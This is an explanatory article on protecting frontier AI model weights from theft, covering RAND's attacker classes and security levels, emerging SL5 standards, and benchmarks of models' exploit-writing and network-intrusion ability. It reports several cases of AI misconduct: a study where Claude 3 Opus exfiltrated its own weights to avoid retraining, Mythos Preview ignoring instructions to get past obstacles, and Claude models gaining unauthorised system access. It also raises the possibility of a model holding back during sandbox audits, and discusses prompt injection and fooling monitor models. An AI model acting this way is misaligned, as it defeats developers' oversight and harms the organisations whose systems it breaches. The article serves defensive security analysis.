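# Securing AI model weights against attackers who use frontier models

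## Model weights, the systems that hold them, and why the problem is circular

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and they determine how the trained model turns an input into an output. Frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, have a great many weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fill two terabytes, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte". Weight security is the part of computer security that tries to stop anyone from copying the weights without permission.

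*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, argued that weights deserve separate treatment from a laboratory's other secrets. Weights combine the results of all the spending on a model's computing power, training data and improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and later models have long since exceeded both figures. Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets, because nobody can memorise two terabytes of them and few jobs require reading them all. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture (the layout of the calculation, before training fills in the numbers), and many colleagues need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources.

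### What a thief gets

According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power to use it. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than $5 per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. But a model of several terabytes still needs a rack of expensive chips, so the need for computing power would stop a hobbyist much more easily than a company or a state.

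A thief who steals a model's weights does not get some of its safeguards and can soon remove the others. A developer that serves a model over the internet trains it to refuse dangerous requests, screens the traffic with separate programs called classifiers, and keeps logs that let staff close an account. The classifiers and logs are not in the weights file, so the thief does not get them. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of openly released models remove them with a little further training, known as fine-tuning.

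What a model can be used for depends partly on the systems around its weights, as two of Anthropic's products show. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public behind broader classifiers and offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Anthropic judged from its own testing that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards on these models is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

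The owner also cannot take back copied weights. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers release a model's weights on purpose, a hosting site can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can store it and post it elsewhere. An owner can, however, cut off someone who is misusing access to a model it hosts. In April 2026, according to the same blogger, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then the company's most closely held model. They never got the weights, so Anthropic could end their use of the model by shutting them out, which it did within 90 minutes of finding out.

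Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Models have leaked, however. RAND cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in January 2024, and judged that at least one of the two was among the leading models when it leaked. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred, because copying leaves the original in place and a victim may never notice.

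The loss shrinks with time. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, so a thief gets capabilities some months before everyone else has them. Those months matter a lot when the capability is breaking into computers. Anthropic used that time to help secure critical software before it released a Mythos-class model to the public.

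### Where the weights sit

Model weights are produced on a training cluster, a large set of specialised chips wired together. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting deployed models, describes these clusters as fairly uniform, purpose-built and tightly configured, which helps defenders. Much of the protection comes from network boundaries. Segmentation divides a company's network into zones, so that an intruder cannot move straight from the office systems to the cluster. Access rights follow the rule of least privilege, which means each person or program can reach only what the task requires.

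Training is also when a model first acts. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks by writing and running commands on real machines, and earns rewards for success. Anthropic confines those commands to sandboxes, sealed-off environments that should have no general access to the cluster. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, the company conceded that an attacker as skilled as that model might sometimes escape a misconfigured sandbox.

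Encryption protects the weights as they move between machines and while they are in storage between training and use, where it makes a stolen disk useless without the key. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists rules in its cloud accounts that block anyone from writing weights to a location outside its perimeter. Anthropic also described a two-party control in May 2025. An employee who wants access must present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Attackers can bypass these protections if they find a less secure copy of the weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists such extra copies of sensitive data among the ways around a security system.

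Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, spreads the weights most widely. *CloakLM* points out that they go to rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions. The same file stays in service unchanged through millions of requests. Developers can't cut the servers off from the internet, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours. They can narrow the interface, so that a server only takes in text and returns text, with no command for reading the file. On shared machines, isolation software keeps one tenant's programs out of another's memory. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights during inference, because the chip has to compute with readable numbers. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at this stage by using hardware to keep data sealed from the machine's operator even during processing.

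A developer that rents computing must also trust the provider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers, and that Anthropic probably could not withstand corporate spies inside those companies. Anthropic requires its partners to match its controls, including protection against their own insiders and approval before anyone accesses a deployed model. However, this requirement does not show that the partners' controls work, and outsiders have little evidence for judging them.

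Staff machines are a security risk even when they hold no weights, because they hold credentials for other systems. Anthropic lets only pre-approved software run on these machines, ties logins to hardware keys and approved devices, makes privileged users sign in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the credentials are valid. Guest management and layered office security guard against physical attacks, such as stealing a laptop or planting a listening device.

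### How a break-in proceeds

Anthropic's 2025 threat model describes an attack in phases. The attacker gets in through staff devices, suppliers, physical intrusion or exposed cloud systems, then expands this limited access, and finally takes the data out.

Attackers often get in through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. Many intrusions don't involve a zero-day. Nevo's list of routes also includes known but unpatched flaws, cracked passwords, configuration mistakes, bribery and extortion.

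Once inside, the intruder usually wants administrator access, which lets a user read any file on a machine, install programs and switch off its defences. On a server that works with unprotected weights, this access is normally enough to read them. The intruder must then copy the weights out of the system meant to hold them, a step called exfiltration. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes the basic case, in which an attacker compromises the data centre and smuggles the weights out over the network.

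*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies two advantages for the defender: the weight file is large, and a model's traffic is predictable and mostly text. The attacker's advantage is that customers make enormous numbers of calls every day, so a steady stream of outgoing data looks normal.

### Three attackers

Models matter here chiefly as agents. An agent is a model set up to carry out long tasks on its own with tools such as a command line, and those tasks can include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The problem is circular because software protects the weights, and the weights encode, among other things, the ability to defeat software. A more capable model is more valuable to steal, and an attacker who has it can steal the next model's weights more easily.

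How circular the problem is depends on who the attacker is, and discussions often conflate three cases. In the first, an outsider attacks a laboratory with a public model or a rival's model of similar strength. In the second, a thief uses a stolen model to attack another target. In the third, the model itself is the attacker, working from inside the laboratory that is testing or using it.

| Attacker | Access | Time | Computing power | Intent |
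|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a public or rival model | None at the start | Ample, unless a provider closes the account | Rented with the model, or the attacker's own | Hostile from the start |
| Thief with a stolen model | Full control of the stolen model, none at the next target | Ample, though the model ages | The thief must supply it | Hostile from the start |
| Model inside the laboratory | Already inside, sometimes with valid credentials | The length of a task, partly under monitoring | The laboratory's own | Usually none, but it can arise |

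Outsiders are the best documented of these attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) collects cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which outsiders misused its public models. The company sees more danger in models helping across a whole operation than in their mass-producing attack code, because that help lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. But the provider can monitor someone who rents a model, and someone who downloads an open model gets abilities about a year behind the frontier. A state or company with its own frontier model has neither limitation.

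There is no public case so far of an attacker using a stolen frontier model, so this threat is inferred. The thief would have frontier capabilities in complete privacy and could fine-tune the model for intrusion. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that are hard to find from outside. Stolen weights could be used the same way. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor the work of other Claude models, so a thief who learned to fool one of them might also be able to fool the monitors.

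The model inside the laboratory already has the access that the other two are trying to gain. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe such agents as combining the difficulties of insider and outsider threats, because they have broad access, as an employee does, and operate at a scale no group of employees could match. Since they have no body, they need a person's help to plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password written in a notebook.

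It is unclear whether a model would try to steal its own weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, an older model. They fine-tuned the model on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Because the researchers staged the opportunity, the result shows that such a motive can be induced but does not show that it is common.

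A model can also cause harm without being inclined to escape. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and ordinary norms to get past technical obstacles, and in 2026 Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In its April update, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's likely lack of inclination to copy itself out as a moderate protection against that risk. It rated weight security, together with other blocks and after-the-fact monitoring, as a weak one. Anthropic was therefore relying more on the model's disposition than on its own security measures, although it also thought that an escaped model would struggle to keep itself running.

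An outside attacker who lacks access may also be able to use an agent inside that has it, by planting instructions in material the agent reads. This is called prompt injection, and it can work even though the agent normally has no intent to attack. Gekker and colleagues add that the agent might then decide how to proceed without contacting the attacker again, which removes one of the signals that defenders look for.

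### The laboratory's lead

In most of these contests the laboratory has the stronger model because it has the model first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that frontier companies use new models internally for weeks or months before any release; for Mythos Preview the period was at least six weeks. Some models are never released. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) describes one that Anthropic's staff use heavily and that the company found noticeably better at many internal tasks. A laboratory can use such a model to search its own code, which outsiders mostly cannot read, before anyone else has one as capable.

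That advantage is real, but it solves only part of the problem. Nevo puts the codebases of leading laboratories at up to billions of lines, and an intruder needs only one usable path through them or through a supplier's code that the laboratory cannot fix. Attackers can also use a new tool at once, while defenders must evaluate it, get approvals and coordinate its deployment on critical systems. Those steps can easily take up a six-week lead. If the attacker is the laboratory's own model, defenders may have no lead at all, because that model is also their strongest defender. One successful theft would also give the whole lead to the thief.

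The incentive to steal model weights is also growing. According to the blogger's summary of Anthropic's August report, customer checks and defences against distillation (training a cheaper model on a better one's answers) make the legitimate routes to a model's abilities more expensive, which makes theft more attractive by comparison.

Using the strongest model as a guard creates another circular problem. Anthropic has Mythos Preview search its sandboxes for flaws. Partly on that basis, the company judged in April that the model was "somewhat likely" to fail to break out of them, provided it had not been consistently holding back in the search. A second copy of the model is a poor check on the first, since agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots and fall for the same tricks. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement, namely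 human review, limits enforced by hardware, and mathematical proof that a piece of software cannot take forbidden actions.

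## Rating attackers and defences: the RAND security levels and the standards built on them

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, from which later standards take their terms, sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level should stop the attacker class of the same number. RAND wanted to give laboratories and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Several laboratories had promised security in proportion to their models' dangers but had not yet published concrete plans, so two companies could make the same promise and mean very different things.

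### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND began by listing 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. The vast majority of the 38 have been used in real attacks, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

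Four of RAND's nine attack categories cover conventional hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code by exploiting a software flaw, or log in with credentials obtained by trickery or password cracking. They can also undermine the access-control system itself, for example through a weakness in its encryption, or bypass it by finding a misconfigured machine or a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth category, specific to AI, includes exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and trying to rebuild a model from its answers.

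The other four categories mostly take the attacker away from the keyboard:

- Access to hard-to-reach data and networks includes wiretaps and side channels, which are unintended signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions.
- Unauthorised physical access ranges from planting a small device to an armed break-in or even a military takeover.
- Supply-chain attacks come through vendors, equipment or code that the laboratory takes from others.
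- Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

Spending more on one category does not make up for a gap in another, since a laboratory with flawless software can still lose its weights to an engineer who takes a bribe.

### Five attackers and five defences

RAND defined the attacker classes mainly by staff, time and money. The classes mark thresholds on a continuum, and each can do everything the classes below it can.

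| Attacker class | Staff and time | Budget, up to | Typical operations | Matching level and its main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: standard commercial security |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2: best practice throughout, weights only on servers |
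| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | SL3: insider-threat programme, copy-resistant interfaces, two independent layers |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, one year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state agencies | SL4: critical protections in hardware, four independent layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, several years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states | SL5: isolated network, eight independent layers |

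OC3 covers two quite different attackers. One is a criminal group with ten professionals and its own attack infrastructure but no initial access. The other is an insider, such as a senior researcher, who has much less money and hacking skill but already has access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though not entirely the same measures.

The two highest classes also have resources that are not for sale. A state can give its hackers legal cover and intercept communications, and an OC5 operation can use access that the state has built up over decades. RAND estimated that the leading countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. For comparison, it cited a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

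RAND then scored all 190 pairings of vector and attacker class from 1 to 5. A 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus any particular defence that the vector consists of beating. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it is only one step in a theft. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, which may be why a military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5.

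RAND used the scores to help assign each defensive measure to a security level. A measure against a given attack vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that vector. For example, finding and exploiting an individual zero-day scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so defences against it should begin at SL2. RAND then adjusted the lists of measures in repeated consultations with experts, partly to make the defences overlap.

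SL1 is roughly what a company gets by buying ordinary security products and using them properly. RAND advised companies at this level not to build their own tools, because doing so would be more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. SL2 applies the industry's best practices everywhere. The weights stay off laptops, all copies are kept on a small number of monitored systems, and outside testers look for weaknesses. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

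A company at SL3 must assume the attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as an employee's login or a zero-day. It lets fewer people work with the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. It holds its suppliers to its own security standard and hires an elite outside team, with access to the design and code, to attack it. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so a single failure does not expose them.

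At SL4, the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Hardware limits the rate of output, and confidential computing protects the weights during use. The security team must be able to find zero-days itself and must have experience with state attackers. The company also tests some employees' integrity and vets its investors. RAND wanted four independent layers at this level because it expected OC4 attackers to have many zero-days, and techniques that might be years ahead of public knowledge.

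SL5 doubles the layers to eight. The model's weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside except when the model is serving users, and nobody gets physical access without supervision. RAND says that systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND (2024) judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and suggested that developing and deploying the critical measures might take about five years.

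### What the ratings rest on

RAND based the scores on the opinions of 32 people it interviewed: 14 from frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND estimated the central opinion rather than calculating a strict average. It overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker when there was evidence that such attackers had done it.

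The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about state attackers, particularly about side channels and who has zero-days at scale. They also disagreed fundamentally about the highest defences. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a laboratory cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or infeasible.

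RAND warned that its scores may understate the threat. Many of its national security experts reported that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on detected attacks would be too low. Estimating the cost of each attack as if the attacker had to start from nothing is also misleading, because a state that has already paid for a tool can reuse it at little cost.

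The lists of measures are preliminary too. RAND called them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected to correct them. A company could implement every item on the SL3 list and still be vulnerable to an OC3 attacker, either because it made a mistake in one measure or because the list does not cover the attacker's route.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later extended the scale to the techniques that make models better, drawing on 20 experts and covering 44 attack vectors. These secrets can leak in conversation, and the experts were most worried about human intelligence gathering. They also judged that even OC1 attackers could feasibly use several routes that depend mainly on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed credentials and misconfigured systems.

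### When a model supplies the labour

AI makes RAND's attacker classes harder to apply, because RAND measured capacity in people and money. It defined an OC4 operation as roughly comparable to 100 specialists working for a year. Read literally, that definition would nearly cover ten criminals whose agents do the work of 90 more people. If the "several months" in RAND's definition of OC3 means six, OC3 has about 60 person-months of labour and OC4 has 1,200. Cheap agents could close much of that twentyfold gap, at least for work done on a computer.

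RAND's 2024 report hardly addresses this possibility. It notes that feasibility may change substantially over time, and it marks seven vectors that could change very rapidly: the five AI-specific vectors, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and password cracking. Finding zero-days is not among them, yet within about a year someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, called this a new milestone in the threat from agents.

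More recent work still measures attackers in human terms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged. In their main findings on attack vectors, they treat AI as a weakness inside the developer. A coding assistant might show employees secrets they are not authorised to see, or an attacker might poison training data so that the finished model leaks information. The task force's own draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the main adversary as comparable to 1,000 people. It treats a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Neither document puts an outside attacker in a higher class for having a strong model.

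Whether such an attacker belongs in a higher class therefore has to be inferred, and RAND's scores are a useful place to start. OC3 and OC4 have the same score on 14 of the 38 vectors, differ by one point on 18, and differ by two points on only six, which are the first six rows of the table below. RAND assigned the scores but did not make the judgement in the last column.

| Attack vector | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Could a model close the gap? |
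|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Largely |
| Finding less secure copies of the data | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Partly |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Little |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Little |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Little |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Little |
| Finding individual zero-days | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Largely |
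| Compromising code the target uses | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Largely |

Models can most easily replace the work of finding flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. An OC3 group can probably find one zero-day already, but unlike a state it lacks a steady supply, which depends heavily on skilled labour. Models can also persist at slow, dull work, such as searching a large network for a forgotten copy of the weights. An agent can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing power and nobody detects it.

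The other gaps depend on things that a model can't easily provide. It can help write a message to an employee, but someone still has to pay the bribe or carry out the threat. Intercepting a shipment of chips requires people in the right place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts rated hardware supply-chain attacks as much harder than software ones for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because the hardware attacks require physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a lasting presence. A model also can't give criminals legal protection, so they risk arrest, which a state's own hackers usually don't.

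An OC3 group with a strong model therefore comes close to OC4 in software but stays at OC3 in the physical world. RAND's single scale has no class for that combination, since each class is supposed to include every capacity of the ones below.

How much the remaining difference protects a laboratory depends on its defences. A group that can reach the weights entirely through software, which is most likely when they are on servers connected to the internet, does not need wiretaps or spies. On an isolated SL5 network, an attacker would probably need a person or a device inside, and a model would help less. Models therefore weaken the middle levels most. A laboratory worried only about criminals has reason to adopt SL4's software and hardware protections early, and can reasonably leave the measures against wiretaps and spies for later.

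AI may close the gap between OC2 and OC3 even more easily. An OC2 attacker is one capable person with a few weeks, so they lack skilled labour. The ratings for six attack vectors rise from 2 to 4 between these classes. Five of the six largely involve software, and the other is planting a portable device. However, the ratings for bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4, and a model would not help a lone hacker much with those.

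Cheap labour also allows more attempts. RAND scores one operation against one target, and notes that the overall chance of success rises with the number of operations. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, which earns a score of 1. If ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The real figure would be lower if the attempts could all fail for the same reason, such as a good defence they all face. Even so, RAND's rule for placing defensive measures treats a score of 1 as infeasible, which is harder to justify when attempts cost very little.

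These scores describe attacks on a weakly defended company in 2024, so they don't show how much a model would help against SL3 defences. OC3 attackers already have the top score for social engineering and for expanding their access once inside, so further help from a model in those areas would not raise their scores. The imagined company also has no AI to help defend it, whereas real laboratories do.

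States will use models too, so each class of attacker may become more dangerous than it was when RAND drew up its lists of measures, even if every attacker stays in the same class. A laboratory that meets the 2024 list for SL4 might then fail to stop an OC4 operation in 2026. "SL4" therefore has to mean that a laboratory can stop OC4 attackers, and the measures need regular revision.

A model working inside a laboratory fits the scale worst, because it can have the access of RAND's OC3 insider and far more skill and labour than RAND expected of an insider.

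### From levels to standards

Three efforts are now turning parts of RAND's framework, or the concerns behind it, into standards. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group founded in March 2025, has published the most detailed one. It wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The target is close to what RAND's five-year estimate from 2024 would imply, but it may still be too late for the group's purposes. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before SL5 is ready.

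Thiergart and colleagues released a preliminary version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The web edition, updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in ten families. The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so it sets out only what an organisation must add or change. The task force chose this form because high-security organisations already use and trust the catalogue, and because it makes the new requirements easy to see. SL5 would therefore require most controls from existing high-security standards as well as these 43.

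The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also independently recommends adapting SP 800-53 with overlays. It reviewed widely used security standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. Ordinary data centres, for example, inspect traffic as it enters or leaves, but the heaviest traffic in a training cluster runs between its own chips, at speeds that make inspection difficult. Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model that let a run resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the weights.

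The first version of the SL5 Standard focuses on facilities, hardware and staff because they take the longest to prepare. A laboratory can't quickly rebuild a data centre to stop electronic emissions from leaking. Chip makers need years to add security features, so laboratories have to request them while the chips are being designed. Vetting enough people also takes time. The standard sets five tiers of staff access, and unescorted entry to the most sensitive areas requires the highest tier and a second person.

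The standard is designed to stop RAND's OC5 attacker, but RAND considered only theft of the weights, whereas the task force also wants to protect models and research from tampering and disruption. Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes more tempting when rival countries are close to automating AI research, because even a short delay could make one of them lose the lead permanently. The standard can require a network with no external connections because it is meant mainly for a laboratory whose most valuable models do research internally, and such a laboratory has less need to serve them to customers.

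Serving customers from an SL5 facility is a harder problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links and mathematically verified components. These sites would have limited connectivity and software that stays unchanged, which would be a serious constraint for a company that updates its products often.

The task force doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the industry and strict separation of information too damaging to productivity. Laboratories also employ many foreign specialists whom they could not replace. The task force is also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between SL5 sites against a state. If not, sites would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one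 model across several sites. The draft names misaligned models as a threat but leaves measures specific to them to later versions.

RAND is working on a standard for a lower level. The programme of a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), includes a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard". Little else about the standard is public. If it follows RAND's definition of SL3, it is meant to protect against crime syndicates and insiders, and a laboratory could meet it without disconnecting from the internet. It would also cover the level that cheap AI labour seems to threaten most.

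NIST's own project starts from the data centre rather than from RAND's attacker classes. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST's draft SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They divided a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and looked for threats that the existing guidance misses. The access zone, for instance, has to do much more than it does in a supercomputer. The draft's recommendations are basic and voluntary. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

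Guo and Tomlinson present the draft, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026, as groundwork for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, site perimeter, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project. Those areas include much of what the SL5 Task Force thinks laboratories must start on first.

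## How well current models attack computer systems

RAND classified attackers by their people, time and money, so a model changes an attacker's class only to the extent that it can do the work of skilled people. Researchers have tested how well models do this work on known software flaws, simulated networks and real products. A small security company has also broken into a frontier laboratory with a model's help, and governments and AI companies report on how criminals and states use models. The tests give clear numbers but leave out much of what protects a weight store. In real attacks, models are used against a target's actual defenses, but most of the recorded attacks hit easy targets.

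### Turning a known flaw into an attack

An attacker who has found a flaw still has to write an exploit for it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this step, built from 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel.

For each task, an agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. The agent must submit a secret string that only such an exploit can reach. A second AI agent then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other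 on 56.

In the main experiment, the researchers switched off the AI providers' safety filters and the computers' standard defences against exploits. They then repeated the successful attempts with the computers' defences on.

| Model | Reached the secret through any flaw | Reached it through the intended flaw | Succeeded again with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
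| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open weights) | 11 | 4 | 0 |

One of the standard defences places a program at an unpredictable location in memory, so an exploit can't use known addresses. Together, the defences stopped 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's exploits and all of those from the four weakest models. They are worth having, but a laboratory can't rely on them alone against the strongest models.

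The kernel results matter most for weight security, because the kernel controls the whole machine and a flaw in it can give an intruder administrator access. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12, while no other model exploited more than one. With the defences on, GPT-5.5 still exploited eight and Mythos Preview three.

The exploits were also cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, including failures, or roughly $260 for each exploit that used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task and no specialised tools, so a determined attacker could probably do better. When they extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well past the second hour.

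The two strongest models often reached the secret through a flaw other than the one the task specified. Some of these may have been known flaws in old software. In other cases, the agent decided the specified flaw was useless and searched the source code for another, so the benchmark also provides some evidence that models can find flaws.

OpenAI has since reported a much higher total. In July 2026, its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests that included this benchmark. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, which means that models have solved the other 700 (78 per cent) at least once. That count pools many attempts, some with far more computing power than OpenAI's customers can use, so it does not mean that any one model would solve 78 per cent in a single run.

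The 198 unsolved tasks are weak evidence of a limit on what models can do, because some may have no solution. The benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow this kind of exploit even with the defences off, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research group Epoch AI. Models have already solved a larger share than that, so either the estimate was too low or OpenAI's count includes answers reached in some other way.

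Ordinary customers can't use all of this ability. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88 per cent of cases the filters blocked it before it took any action. The scores in the table therefore apply to someone who has bypassed the filters or never faced them, such as a state with its own model, a thief with stolen weights, or the laboratory's own staff and agents.

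### Attacking whole networks

Stealing weights takes a chain of such steps across many machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole chains on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI places an agent on the network, gives it an objective, and leaves it to work out the steps and carry them out.

An AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its first two cyber ranges. One involves a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used on an attempt added about the same amount of progress. The researchers found no point at which more computing power stopped helping, so an attacker who can afford more of it can get further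 with the same model.

Models improved quickly on both ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the company network attack. AISI then tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial attack, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled in 4.7 months, even before these two models appeared.

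The Last Ones represents a small company with weak defences, so success there is weak evidence about how a model would fare against a frontier laboratory. AISI therefore built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results for the hardest range, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a route through it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes it as a hardened enterprise network.

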